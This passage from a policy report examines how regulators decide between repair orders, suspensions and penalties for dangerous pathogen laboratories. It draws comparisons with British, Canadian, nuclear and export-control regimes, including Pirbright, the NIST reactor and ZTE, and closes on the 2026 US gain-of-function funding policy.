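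The pyramid has a serious limitation for dangerous research. It places suspension near the top, above criminal prosecution, because it treats a stop as a punishment for companies that have refused milder demands. The select agent programme uses suspension mainly to protect against danger, so even an honest and cooperative laboratory may have to close on the first day. Baldwin and Black (2008) argue more generally in *Really Responsive Regulation* that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic.

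They also doubt that a regulator can easily become lenient again after using a harsh sanction, because the sanction may have damaged the relationship that persuasion depends on. Some organisations do not respond to the pyramid. A laboratory might break the rules because nobody there understands them, or because competition for grants matters more to it than anything the regulator does. Taking such a laboratory through each step would waste time. In later work Braithwaite accepted much of this and proposed that regulators still begin by negotiating, but then deter calculating firms and disable incompetent ones, for instance by revoking their licences.

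Baldwin and Black also report an objection about fairness. If a regulator's response depends on cooperation, a company that causes great harm but apologises may fare better than one that commits a minor breach and argues about it. A licensing authority could avoid some of this unfairness by deciding whether to stop work on the basis of danger alone, and considering cooperation when it decides whether to trust a repair plan. Blame would then matter mainly for the referral. The programme's published criteria roughly follow this pattern, although some of its grounds for suspension, such as a broken repair plan, concern conduct more than danger.

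### Penalties too large to use

Coffee's article explains why a regulator may fail to carry out a severe threat even when it has the legal power to do so. It starts with what he calls the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from an offence and has an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. Becker's formula requires a fine of $12.5 million, but the company cannot pay more than $10 million, so raising the fine above that adds no deterrence.

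Large penalties also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Coffee lists shareholders, creditors, workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. Suspending a laboratory would likewise hurt doctoral students who cannot finish their experiments and patients waiting for a treatment. Judges see this harm and are reluctant to impose large penalties. After a price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, about 0.1 per cent of its profit. Coffee also cites cases in which local communities, politicians and newspapers forced the Federal Trade Commission to withdraw enforcement actions against companies.

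A partial suspension harms fewer innocent people than a full one, so officials are more likely to carry out a threat to impose it. A laboratory that knows this has more reason to take the threat seriously.

A stop can also affect the person who made the decision. Coffee argues that most corporate offences start with lower and middle managers, whose interests differ from the company's. A company might refuse a 40 per cent risk of getting caught, but a manager who otherwise faces a 50 per cent chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may accept it. The nearest equivalent in a university is probably a scientist whose next grant depends on an experiment awaiting approval. Closing the laboratory would affect that scientist directly, while a fine on the university would hardly do so.

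Severe penalties also put pressure on the innocent to settle. Coffee calculates that a company with only a 10 per cent chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit would sensibly pay $2.5 million to settle it, because the expected loss is $3 million. Suspension adds to this pressure. A laboratory that loses $1 million for each month of closure would lose $3 million during a three-month appeal, even if it won. It might therefore admit to faults it doesn't have, or pay a fine it doesn't owe, in the hope of reopening sooner. This gives the officials who decide on reopening a reason not to make it conditional on paying a penalty.

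### Does gradual escalation work in practice?

The evidence is fairly weak. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses perceived an enforcement agency's reactions and counter-reactions throughout investigation and enforcement. They distinguished tit for tat from a "restorative" approach, which broadly means that the regulator expresses disapproval but treats the firm with respect. They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did occur, there was slight evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. For the restorative approach, there was clearer evidence of better attitudes but not of better behaviour.

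This tests what firms believed about the regulator, which may differ from what the regulator did. But firms can respond only to threats they notice, so the fact that so few noticed any escalation is evidence against the theory. In other research, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better, and had better attitudes to it, when they saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission as both strong and fair. Only a minority saw the commission as responsive in the way the theory recommends. However, John Braithwaite's website lists several later publications as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime.

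None of these studies concerned dangerous pathogens. The Australian research dealt with competition and consumer law, where a regulator can safely try persuasion first and see whether it fails. The theory is therefore more useful for dealing with a laboratory that keeps poor records than with one where a worker has just been infected.

### What else influences the decision

A regulator rarely knows h or Tc, and has to infer them partly from the laboratory's conduct. A laboratory that has broken three promises to fix its inventory will probably take longer than it says, so the regulator should raise its estimate of Tc. A laboratory that has lied about an infection may be hiding other accidents, which is a reason to raise the estimate of h. Deliberate breaches are a reason to raise both. Intent also matters for blame, but even a regulator that cared only about safety would trust a dishonest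 laboratory less.

Staff and evidence also affect the choice. A supervised repair takes up inspectors' time for months, while a closed laboratory needs little attention until it asks to reopen. An agency with few inspectors might therefore close laboratories it could otherwise have supervised, or accept written assurances instead of doing either. Baldwin and Black add that officials may avoid the milder steps until they have enough evidence for the harshest one. In English sea fisheries, officials issued written warnings for some offences only if the evidence would have stood up in court, a standard that removes most of the advantage of having warnings.

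Enforcement may also be divided among several agencies. Baldwin and Black found that several British bodies enforced the same rules on matters such as cattle identification and fly-tipping, and they argue that companies regulated this way may not know whose demands to follow. An American laboratory may have to deal with the CDC about repairs, an inspector general about a fine and the FBI about a missing vial. If its lawyers tell it to admit nothing to the investigators, the inspectors may find it harder to learn what went wrong.

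Public attention tends to push officials towards stopping work. People will blame them if a laboratory they left open causes an outbreak, but hardly anyone will connect a laboratory's closure with a vaccine that arrives a year late. Agency leaders may also respond to pressure from politicians or the media by being strict with a whole class of offenders, and an individual organisation's cooperation then makes little difference.

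Dependence on the licensee has the opposite effect. Stopping a sole supplier such as Dugway does real harm, which belongs in s. But the supplier knows this too, and it can take more risks than a replaceable laboratory because it expects the government to hesitate. A government could reduce the problem in advance by paying for a second supplier, which would make stopping the first less harmful and the threat to stop it more believable.

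Close supervision can also lead to what academics call regulatory capture. Inspectors who spend two years helping a laboratory carry out a plan may begin to see its success as their own and overlook missed deadlines. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role in enforcement to prevent this. That would be difficult in the select agent programme, where outsiders cannot usually see inspection reports.

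### Will laboratories still report their own accidents?

A harsh response to one accident can make the next one harder to discover. Suppose a laboratory has a fault that inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding, and that a full suspension would cost it $3 million. If the regulator always responds with a full suspension, reporting the fault costs the laboratory $3 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $0.9 million. The regulator could make reporting the less costly choice by raising the cost of getting caught above $10 million, but it would then face Coffee's problem of threats that nobody will carry out. Or it could respond to honest reports with a measure that costs the laboratory less than $0.9 million, such as the partial suspension in the earlier example, which would cost $0.75 million in lost work.

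These figures are also invented, and scientists have other reasons to report accidents. An infected worker may need treatment quickly, and many people would report a release because they think it is right. Still, the incentive not to report is real. The laboratory suspended in March 2021 had reported its own inventory discrepancies, and those reports became much of the case against it. The programme had good reason to act after so many failures, but another laboratory could reasonably conclude that it should check its inventory less carefully.

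The evidence on how strict enforcement affects what regulators learn is mostly indirect. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, and Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who arrived like tough law enforcers got little information, while friendly ones learned enough to be tough later. Nursing home inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that people have less reason to inform if the regulator never punishes anyone, because they inform partly to avoid punishment themselves. These field observations don't measure how many reports a stricter policy would lose.

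A regulator that relies on self-reporting and rarely checks can be badly misinformed, as happened in British fisheries. According to Baldwin and Black, officials could inspect only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and crews extensively under-reported their catches. But crews gain directly from under-reporting whether or not penalties are harsh, so this is better evidence for inspections than against sanctions.

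The US Environmental Protection Agency offers large penalty reductions to companies that find and disclose their own violations and meet certain conditions. Its inspectors have also been less likely to visit companies that did so. Companies therefore benefited from disclosure, but this evidence doesn't show how many violations would otherwise have stayed hidden. A pathogen regulator could learn more by comparing the number of self-reported releases before and after a well-known suspension. It would also need surprise inspections to tell whether accidents themselves had become rarer.

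Coffee later argued in *Crime and the Corporation* that authorities should extend leniency only for objective conduct that generates deterrence. For a laboratory, such conduct could include reporting a release before anyone else finds it, handing over the records and paying for an independent check of the repair. An expression of regret would not count. A regulator should still close a dangerous room even if the laboratory has been fully candid, but it could waive a fine.

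## How do pathogen licences abroad, nuclear licences and export licences handle the same choice?

An American laboratory can refuse a corrective action plan. If it accepts one and then misses the deadlines, the select agent programme's main response is to suspend the laboratory's registration, which may be far too severe for the fault. Other licensing authorities have more options between agreeing a voluntary plan and suspending a licence. British inspectors can order a laboratory to repair a fault by a fixed date, and the US nuclear regulator can turn a negotiated repair plan into a legal order. In export control, the US Commerce Department sometimes imposes a ban but does not enforce it as long as the company complies.

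### Pirbright: a licence that inspectors could hardly enforce

Britain once had fewer options than the United States. On 3 August 2007 officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle in Surrey, in southern England. The virus had probably escaped from a site at Pirbright shared by the publicly owned Institute for Animal Health, a small firm called Stabilitech, and Merial, which made foot-and-mouth vaccines. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judged it likely that waste water containing live virus had leaked from the site's drains into the soil, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007).

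Anyone who held the virus needed a licence under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order. In England the agriculture department, Defra, granted the licences and inspected the laboratories, but its inspectors had little power beyond recommending that Defra revoke a licence or telling the local council that a prosecution might be justified. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the system for the government that autumn, knew of no council that had ever prosecuted anyone for breaking a licence condition. He also reported in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) that Defra spent about £100,000 a year on inspecting and licensing these laboratories. Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak above £100 million, about a thousand times that annual spending.

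One Defra official inspected the ten laboratories that handled the most dangerous animal pathogens, and the work took up less than half of his time, according to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee. Defra was also a major customer for the research and diagnostic work done at Pirbright, which Callaghan considered a conflict of interest. Merial had written letters about the state of the drains before the outbreak, and Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains worked and considered taking action. Defra officials told the committee that they accepted the system could improve, but they did not accept that it had caused the escape. They considered biosecurity the responsibility of the people who managed the site.

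Both positions can be right. The managers had to maintain the drains, but a regulator exists partly for cases in which managers fail to maintain them. A regulator whose only formal measure is to revoke the licence will also find it hard to act over a drain that might be leaking, especially if it needs the vaccines.

Defra suspended Merial's licence after the outbreak. The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007) reported that in September Defra set improvement plans for both Merial and the institute, with inspections to follow. Merial had to install equipment to heat-treat its waste. The licence also required that the drains be relined, sealed and tested, and that all movement over the ground above them be controlled. A chemical treatment plant was the final barrier. Defra and HSE inspected the site in detail, and Defra restored the licence on 6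 November.

On 19 November Merial's staff noticed that they had recovered less virus than expected from the previous week's production. They stopped work and later traced the loss to a leaking valve, which had probably let live virus into the drains without heat treatment. Merial told Defra at 4 p.m. on 20 November, and Defra suspended the licence again with immediate effect. These details come from a statement by the minister, Hilary Benn, reprinted in The Dairy Site's *Stakes Are Raised In Second Round Of FMD Leaks* (2007). Inspectors visited the next morning and were satisfied that the virus had not reached the environment, because the relined drains had held it until the chemical plant could kill it.

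The inspections before the restart had checked the repairs Defra had asked for. The valve was not one of the faults from the summer, and Merial's procedures already required two operators to certify that it was locked shut and to run pressure tests before and after each batch. So an inspection can confirm that a laboratory has met its conditions without showing that the laboratory is safe. Having more than one barrier protected the public in November, since the chemical treatment still worked after the virus had got past the heat treatment.

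Merial Animal Health later told Parliament that it had shut down production voluntarily, which is compatible with Benn's account because the company had stopped work a day before Defra acted. The suspension still mattered because it meant Merial could not restart without Defra's permission, even after it replaced the valve on 20 November. It did not get the licence back until February 2008, according to The Dairy Site's *Merial's SAPO Licence Restored* (2008). In the meantime it added a second valve and more containment. Its spokesman called the vaccines "urgently-needed", and the company also ran the world's largest bank of ingredients for foot-and-mouth vaccines, so the three-month suspension probably harmed others besides Merial.

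### How British inspectors choose between two notices

The government accepted Callaghan's recommendations. HSE took over inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008 and licensing on 1 April 2015, according to HSE's *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*. A new version of the order, *The Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* (2008), lets inspectors serve an improvement notice on a laboratory that is breaking a licence condition, or that has broken one and is likely to do so again. If inspectors think the work may involve a risk of serious harm to animals, they can serve a prohibition notice, which bans the activity until the laboratory has dealt with the cause.

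HSE has long used the same pair of notices in ordinary workplaces, where the test for a prohibition is a risk of serious personal injury. Its guidance, HSE's *Types of notice*, explains how they work under general safety law:

| | Improvement notice | Prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require a breach of the law? | Yes | No, only a risk of serious injury |
| When does it take effect? | The recipient has at least 21 days to comply | Immediately, or after a set period |
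| What happens during an appeal? | The notice has no effect until the appeal ends | The notice stays in force unless a tribunal decides otherwise |

The different treatment of appeals makes sense. An employer ordered to improve its training records endangers few people by waiting for the result of its appeal, but one ordered to stop using a dangerous machine could injure somebody if it kept using the machine until the hearing.

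British law no longer requires a risk to be imminent before inspectors can stop work, so its written threshold is lower than the one in the select agent programme's guide. Inspectors can also delay a prohibition when stopping immediately would be more dangerous than continuing, for example in the middle of an industrial process. A laboratory with infected animals could also need a delay, because somebody has to feed the animals and dispose of them safely.

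Inspectors can serve both notices over the same problem, for example by banning the use of an unguarded machine and separately ordering the employer to correct the poor maintenance that left it unguarded. An improvement notice cannot require more than the law does, and it must set a task that the employer can finish. An inspector can therefore order a company to set up a maintenance system by a certain date, but not to keep a guard in good condition for ever. The notice does not need the recipient's agreement, unlike an American corrective action plan, and HSE would normally prosecute an employer who ignored one.

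To decide between the measures, inspectors use HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*. They first deal with any risk of serious injury, by banning the activity or by seizing the dangerous material. Then they estimate the "risk gap", meaning the difference between the risk they found and the risk that would remain if the company met the required standard. They class the gap as extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. For work that needs a licence, they also consider how far the company has departed from its terms. The two together give a starting point:

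| Risk gap | Breach of the licence | Irregularities only |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Revocation, refusal or a formal direction; consider prosecution | Amendment, refusal or variation; consider prosecution |
| Substantial | Revocation, refusal or a formal direction | Amendment, refusal or variation |
| Moderate | Amendment, refusal or variation | Amendment |
| Nominal | Amendment | Letter |
| Nil or negligible | Amendment | Letter or verbal warning |

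Suppose a laboratory must heat its liquid waste before it enters the drains, and inspectors find the heater has been failing. If chemical treatment downstream reliably kills any pathogens that survive, they might class the gap as moderate and amend the licence, for instance by requiring a test of the heater before every batch. If the chemical treatment is also unreliable, the gap could be extreme, and the inspectors would consider a formal direction or revocation, as well as prosecution. They then adjust the result for the laboratory's record and the public interest, and a manager may review it. HSE describes the model as a guide, not a strict set of rules.

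Most of the entries in the table are amendments, which seem to be the most useful part of the British approach. An amended condition binds the laboratory but lets the work continue, so the regulator can tighten the terms without relying on a promise or closing the laboratory.

HSE's inspectors also give luck less weight than the select agent programme does. They first rate the harm that could have happened, and only later consider whether an accident occurred. Two equally careless laboratories should therefore receive the same initial rating, even if only one had an accident. The British model is harder to apply to animal diseases, because its tables measure injuries to people and foot-and-mouth virus is dangerous almost entirely to livestock. Inspectors would have to adapt the tables by analogy.

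HSE can prosecute in England and Wales without handing the case to another agency. Farm Contractor reported the first prosecution under the 2008 order, against the institute at Pirbright, by then called the Pirbright Institute. It concerned two incidents, in November 2012 and January 2013, in a contained area with infected animals. No virus escaped. The court fined the institute £22,000, according to the institute's *Pirbright fined by HSE for breaches of its licence*. Health and Safety Matters' *Biological agent breach results in large fine* reported that a court fined Thermo Electron £40,000 and ordered it to pay £80,000 in costs for holding avian influenza and West Nile virus for nearly two years without a licence. Prosecution matters most in cases like this, where the regulator has no licence to suspend.

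The fines are as modest as most American settlements. They could hardly deter a large organisation by themselves, though a conviction might embarrass it.

Enforcement in Britain is weaker against government laboratories, because the law exempts Crown bodies from binding notices and from prosecution. HSE can instead send a "Crown notice", which has no legal force, and it can censure a body that it would otherwise have had grounds to prosecute. In July 2020 it sent a Crown notice about training staff at the government laboratories at Porton Down to handle infected animals. The laboratories complied by the November deadline, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Dstl*. People who live near American laboratories have no register of such notices, but HSE normally publishes information about Crown notices in one, so the public could see that a department had been sent a notice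 if it then ignored it.

In Northern Ireland the agriculture department, DAERA, still holds the licensing power, while HSE gives technical support. HSE inspectors visited the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute between 2 and 4 December 2025 and reported to the department two weeks later, in a letter that DAERA (2025) published. The department also sponsors the institute, so it has much the same double role that Callaghan criticised at Defra. Using outside inspectors reduces the problem, but the department still decides what to do with their findings.

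### Canada: acting before the science is certain

Canada has a separate statute for this work, the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009). Its preamble states that a lack of full scientific certainty about a pathogen's risks is no reason to postpone protective measures. This principle matters most when officials are considering whether to stop work, because they will rarely know how likely an accident is. It favours suspension in doubtful cases, but officials cannot use it to determine how much doubt is enough.

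In the Parliament of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*, section 19 covers changes to a licence and section 20 covers its suspension or revocation. The bill's list of clauses also includes notice to the licence holder, serious and imminent danger, and review of a decision. This suggests that a laboratory normally hears the case against it before losing its licence, but that officials can act faster when waiting would be dangerous. Under such a rule, officials don't have to choose between fairness and speed in every case.

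The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the licensing programme, monitors whether laboratories comply, and has published annual reports on its work. We found no count of its suspensions or revocations, so we can't tell whether Canada stops laboratories more readily than the United States. The changes in the agency's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* include a lower threshold for reporting, to prevent laboratories from under-reporting potentially dangerous incidents. A lower threshold helps only if laboratories don't expect a suspension for each new report.

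### The NIST reactor: a stop that followed from the licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. It grades violations in four severity levels, from I (the most serious) to IV, and can itself fine licensees or order them to suspend operations. If inspectors suspect that somebody broke the rules deliberately, a separate Office of Investigations within the NRC investigates and can refer possible crimes to the Justice Department. The inspectors who supervise a repair therefore do not have to establish whether anyone lied about it.

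The NRC can also issue a confirmatory order, a tool that the select agent programme lacks. The NRC and the licensee negotiate a set of repairs and deadlines, and once the licensee consents, the NRC issues the agreement as a legally binding order. Missing a deadline is then a violation in itself, which the NRC can punish without first showing that the original fault was dangerous.

The research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in Gaithersburg, Maryland, went through this process after an accident on 3 February 2021. Staff were bringing the reactor up to full power when it shut down because instruments detected high radiation in the exhaust stack, according to the NRC's *Technical Evaluation Report Concerning the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023). One fuel element had overheated because staff had not latched it securely. The public was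 safe, and people on the site received radiation doses well below the legal limits.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that NIST needed the NRC's approval to restart its reactor because the fuel's metal casing had become hotter than the safety limit allowed. Under American nuclear regulations, an operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut its reactor down until the NRC approves a restart. Officials had set this trigger long before, when nobody knew which reactor would exceed the limit or how inconvenient the shutdown would be. They therefore did not have to argue about whether the danger was still imminent, as officials in the select agent programme would have to do before a full suspension.

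An automatic trigger is less open to pressure than an official's judgement, and operators can see in advance exactly what will close their facility. But the trigger must be tied to something measurable that reliably indicates danger. Fuel temperature meets both conditions, but a laboratory's standard of training does not. A few biological events might, such as a confirmed infection or live spores in a sample that the laboratory had certified as dead. A fixed trigger can also keep a facility closed over a fault that no longer threatens anyone.

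The repair took a long time:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2021 | The fuel element overheats and the reactor shuts down |
| 16 March 2022 | The NRC releases its special inspection, which confirms that NIST violated a safety limit |
| 2 August 2022 | The NRC announces the confirmatory order |
| 28 November 2022 | The NRC completes its restart audit |
| 2 March 2023 | The NRC approves a licence amendment for an unusual arrangement of fuel and holds a public meeting |
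| 9 March 2023 | The NRC allows the restart |
| 16 March 2023 | The reactor starts again, at very low power |

The last four steps come from *NBSR Recovery* (2023), a set of slides by Newton, a NIST reactor official. The dates of the inspection and the order come from two 2022 Nuclear News articles, *NRC probe of NIST reactor fuel failure finds apparent violations* and *NIST gets confirmatory order 18 months after research reactor fuel failure*.

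In the order, NIST committed to improving training for fuel handling, safety culture, operating procedures and emergency response, among other things. NIST said at the time that it had already completed some of these improvements and planned others for later. So for the first 18 months the closed reactor was the NRC's main source of leverage, and NIST made many of its repairs without a binding plan. The order probably mattered more after the restart. Once a facility is running again, it has less reason to finish slower work, such as changing its safety culture, and a binding order can keep up the pressure after the shutdown ends.

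The NRC also based its permission on specific checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the regulator checked that the accident had not damaged the reactor's systems, examined what NIST had done under the order and used the results of further inspections. It then continued its increased oversight. HHS published no comparable list of checks for the "safety culture" it promised to correct at the NIH facility in 2025.

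During the restart, however, operators running the reactor at low power detected fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, in the gas that sweeps through it. Newton attributed them to small amounts of leftover material but still listed them as a concern. Nobody could have learned this with the reactor switched off, so a gradual restart is also a test, as it was at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory.

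The NRC is an independent commission and NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, so the NRC did not have the select agent programme's problem of policing laboratories in its own department. This doesn't show that independence made the NRC stricter, because the safety limit would have required the NRC's approval even if it had not been independent.

### ZTE: a ban held in reserve

In export licensing, by contrast, the harm comes from where a product goes, and the authority may never be able to inspect the buyer. Companies can also make a lot of money by lying, which is less often the problem in university laboratories. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can sanction such companies with a denial order, which cuts them off from American exports. It can also suspend the order, so that the ban takes effect only if the company breaks stated conditions.

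In March 2017 BIS used this device against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment that had conspired for years to evade the US trade embargo on Iran. ZTE agreed to a combined civil and criminal penalty of $1.19 billion, then a record, according to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). It paid $892 million, and the authorities suspended the remaining $300 million or so, along with a seven-year denial of export privileges. The conditions barred ZTE from violating the export rules or the order again (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018). The settlement also required ZTE to answer requests for information truthfully, a duty that BIS's *Order Activating Denial Order* treats as essentially repeating the general ban on false statements.

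BIS asked ZTE for information on 2 February 2018. ZTE's reply showed that it had made false statements about how it had disciplined its staff and had not tried to correct them until after the request, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, a law firm's summary. BIS gave the company notice and a chance to respond, then activated the ban on 15 April.

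BIS imposed the ban because ZTE lied about disciplining its staff, not because it made a new illegal shipment. Seven years looks like a very heavy punishment for that. BIS could answer that it knew about ZTE's conduct largely from what ZTE told it, and that a company that lies about disciplining its staff may also lie about its customers. The select agent programme follows the same reasoning when it refers a laboratory to the FBI for knowingly submitting a false document. This reasoning makes the case for a ban stronger than the size of the lie suggests, but it doesn't explain why the ban had to last seven years.

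The ban had wide effects because ZTE depended on American components and software, and network operators and phone users around the world depended on ZTE. BIS issued temporary licences so that people could keep maintaining existing networks and phones, according to WorldECR's *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE*. These licences worked rather like a partial suspension, because they reduced the harm to customers but still kept ZTE from doing normal business.

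In May President Trump announced that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business and had instructed the Commerce Department to make that happen. On 8 June BIS approved a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place another $400 million in an American escrow account (held by a bank on behalf of both sides) within 90 days. BIS lifted the ban in July, about three months after activating it.

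The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) describes three safeguards that remained. ZTE was placed under a new suspended denial order, this time for ten years. It would lose the $400 million if it broke the rules again. For ten years, it had to retain a team of compliance coordinators selected by BIS and answerable to it. ZTE also had to replace its whole board and senior leadership.

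Some people would call this a success, because the ban forced a powerful company to accept terms it would never have accepted voluntarily. Others would say it showed that the United States would not carry out a seven-year ban once it began to hurt. Both readings are reasonable, but the second means that the next company under a suspended ban may not believe it will be enforced. Coffee described the same difficulty with very large penalties.

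The escrow account is a partial solution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban would cost a company $10 billion, but the company thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that the government would keep the ban in force after a breach. The company's expected loss is then $200 million. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of losing $400 million that a bank already holds, its expected loss is $360 million. The smaller penalty deters more because the company thinks it is more likely to be enforced. The government also does not have to collect the money from a company that might be unable to pay, and it can keep the money without putting any customer's network at risk.

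The NRC checked NIST's repairs before it allowed the restart, whereas BIS ended ZTE's ban once the company had made its payments, and left most of the checking to the coordinators afterwards. BIS could do this because a breach of export rules does not usually cause an immediate disaster, and perhaps had to, because nobody can test a company's honesty while it is banned from exporting. This would be a bad model for a laboratory with a leak, because a payment shows that the laboratory has money and wants to resume work, but not that its drains are fixed.

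### Outside monitors and penalties that pay for repair

With both ZTE and the unnamed laboratory suspended in March 2021, the regulator relied on the organisation it was supervising for information. The coordinators at ZTE dealt with this weakness, because a monitor inside an organisation can check its assurances as soon as they are made.

A monitor whom the company selects and can dismiss has reasons to report good news. BIS avoided this problem by selecting the team itself. Monitors who spend ten years with a company may also adopt its point of view, just as inspectors can, and they may have an interest in finding enough problems to justify staying. A resident monitor would not be worth the expense for a laboratory with one faulty inventory, but could suit an organisation that had lied and that the authority could not reasonably close.

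The State Department, which licenses exports of American military equipment, can let a company spend part of its penalty on improving compliance. In August 2024 the defence company RTX accepted a $200 million penalty in a consent agreement over hundreds of alleged export violations. The department suspended half of the penalty on condition that RTX spend that money on compliance improvements the department approved. RTX also had to hire an external compliance officer for at least two years.

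This directs money to fixing the cause of the violations, whereas an ordinary fine would go to the Treasury. It might especially help a university laboratory that has to choose between paying a fine and repairing its ventilation. But RTX would probably have spent something on compliance anyway, so the real penalty may be smaller than $200 million. An authority can limit this problem by counting only spending beyond what the law already requires, although it would then have to judge what the company would have done without the agreement.

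### How much of this would suit dangerous research?

A suspended ban, which takes effect only after further misconduct, suits a laboratory that is safe enough to continue but whose assurances the authority no longer trusts. If there is a present danger, such as bacteria escaping through a drain, the authority has to stop the work immediately. After the second failure at the laboratory with the unreliable inventory, the programme could have told the laboratory that another false assurance would automatically suspend its registration. The programme's existing plans contain a milder threat, because breaking one may lead to suspension but the laboratory cannot be sure that it will.

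Binding repair orders would be easier to adopt and have fewer drawbacks. Some laboratories would probably negotiate harder, because they could not quietly abandon a commitment later, and lawyers could delay the start of repairs. The 18 months before NIST's order illustrate the risk of delay. If a laboratory was still operating, the authority would need temporary restrictions during negotiations.

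None of these regimes has published evidence that its enforcement tools reduce accidents. The British and nuclear tools are more precise than the American pathogen programme's, which is a reason to expect fewer responses that are too strong or too weak, but this comparison is based on rules and individual cases. The table below shows how each regime makes the choice.

| Regime | Who decides on a stop | Is repair voluntary or binding? | What triggers a stop | Who verifies restoration |
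|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent programme | CDC or APHIS | A corrective action plan is voluntary, though breaking one can lead to suspension | Mainly imminent danger; also a broken plan | CDC or APHIS |
| British animal-pathogen licences | HSE | Binding, through an improvement notice or an amended licence | A risk of serious harm to animals, or a serious breach of the licence | HSE |
| Canadian pathogen licences | The health minister | Binding where it is a licence condition | Grounds for suspension under the act, with separate provision for serious and imminent danger | Public Health Agency of Canada |
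| US nuclear licences | The NRC, or the regulations themselves when a reactor exceeds a safety limit | Negotiated, then binding under a confirmatory order | A breach of a safety limit, or an NRC order | NRC |
| US export controls, as applied to ZTE | BIS | Binding under the settlement | A breach of the settlement, including a false statement | BIS confirmed the payments; coordinators whom it selected then monitored conduct |

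## What changes when the sanction is loss of research funding?

A scientist who makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug does not need a select agent registration, because the bacteria are not on the select agent list. The CDC therefore has no registration to suspend if the experiment turns out to be reckless. But a federal agency that funds the work can stop paying for it. Since May 2025 the US government has used this power against a whole category of research.

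On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, in ways that could seriously harm society. It also directed White House officials to develop a permanent policy with the funding agencies within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*.

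NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, first stopped accepting applications for such work. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced on 18 June that the agency would end support for projects in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all the others. NIH refused to consider exceptions. Grant holders had twelve days to search their work for dangerous research that NIH had missed, including collaborations that received no NIH money. The notice did not give the number of projects affected.

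The permanent policy was due in early September 2025, but the White House approved it only on 20 July 2026, and the suspensions continued even then. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), they will end when agencies have published guidance and set up a review body, and NIH can then process the projects under the new rules. A laboratory under a select agent suspension can usually reopen sooner by fixing its faults, but these scientists could not shorten their suspensions because the delay was in the government's own policy process.

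### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces earlier policies that relied mainly on lists of pathogens. It can apply to an experiment with any biological agent, depending on the result the experiment might produce.

| Type of research | Can federal money pay for it? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No |
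| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Only after a review body has checked that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | No |
| Other research that could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

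Research is dangerous under the policy if it could have significant negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making an agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
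6. making its hosts more susceptible
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The policy classes research as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". It gives no figure for this or for a "substantial risk". A scientist who sees a 3 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible therefore cannot tell which category the project belongs in, although the category determines whether it can receive federal money. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq advises institutions to adopt defensible procedures for classifying projects.

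Purely computational work remains eligible for funding, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern. The restrictions apply once somebody proposes to make the agent.

### Who certifies the work, and who has to stop it

The lead scientist checks the project first and must state in writing, before applying for money, whether the research is dangerous or potentially dangerous. The university must certify the application. If the work may be risky, a university committee of at least five experts helps the scientist weigh its risks and benefits. A single government-wide body then reviews potentially dangerous projects, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy describes this body as an independent third party, though the funding agencies set it up and government officials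 sit on it.

The body may audit up to 25 per cent of each year's negative statements at random. So a scientist who wrongly declares a project harmless has at most a one in four chance of a random audit that year, and probably much less, because applicants will file so many statements.

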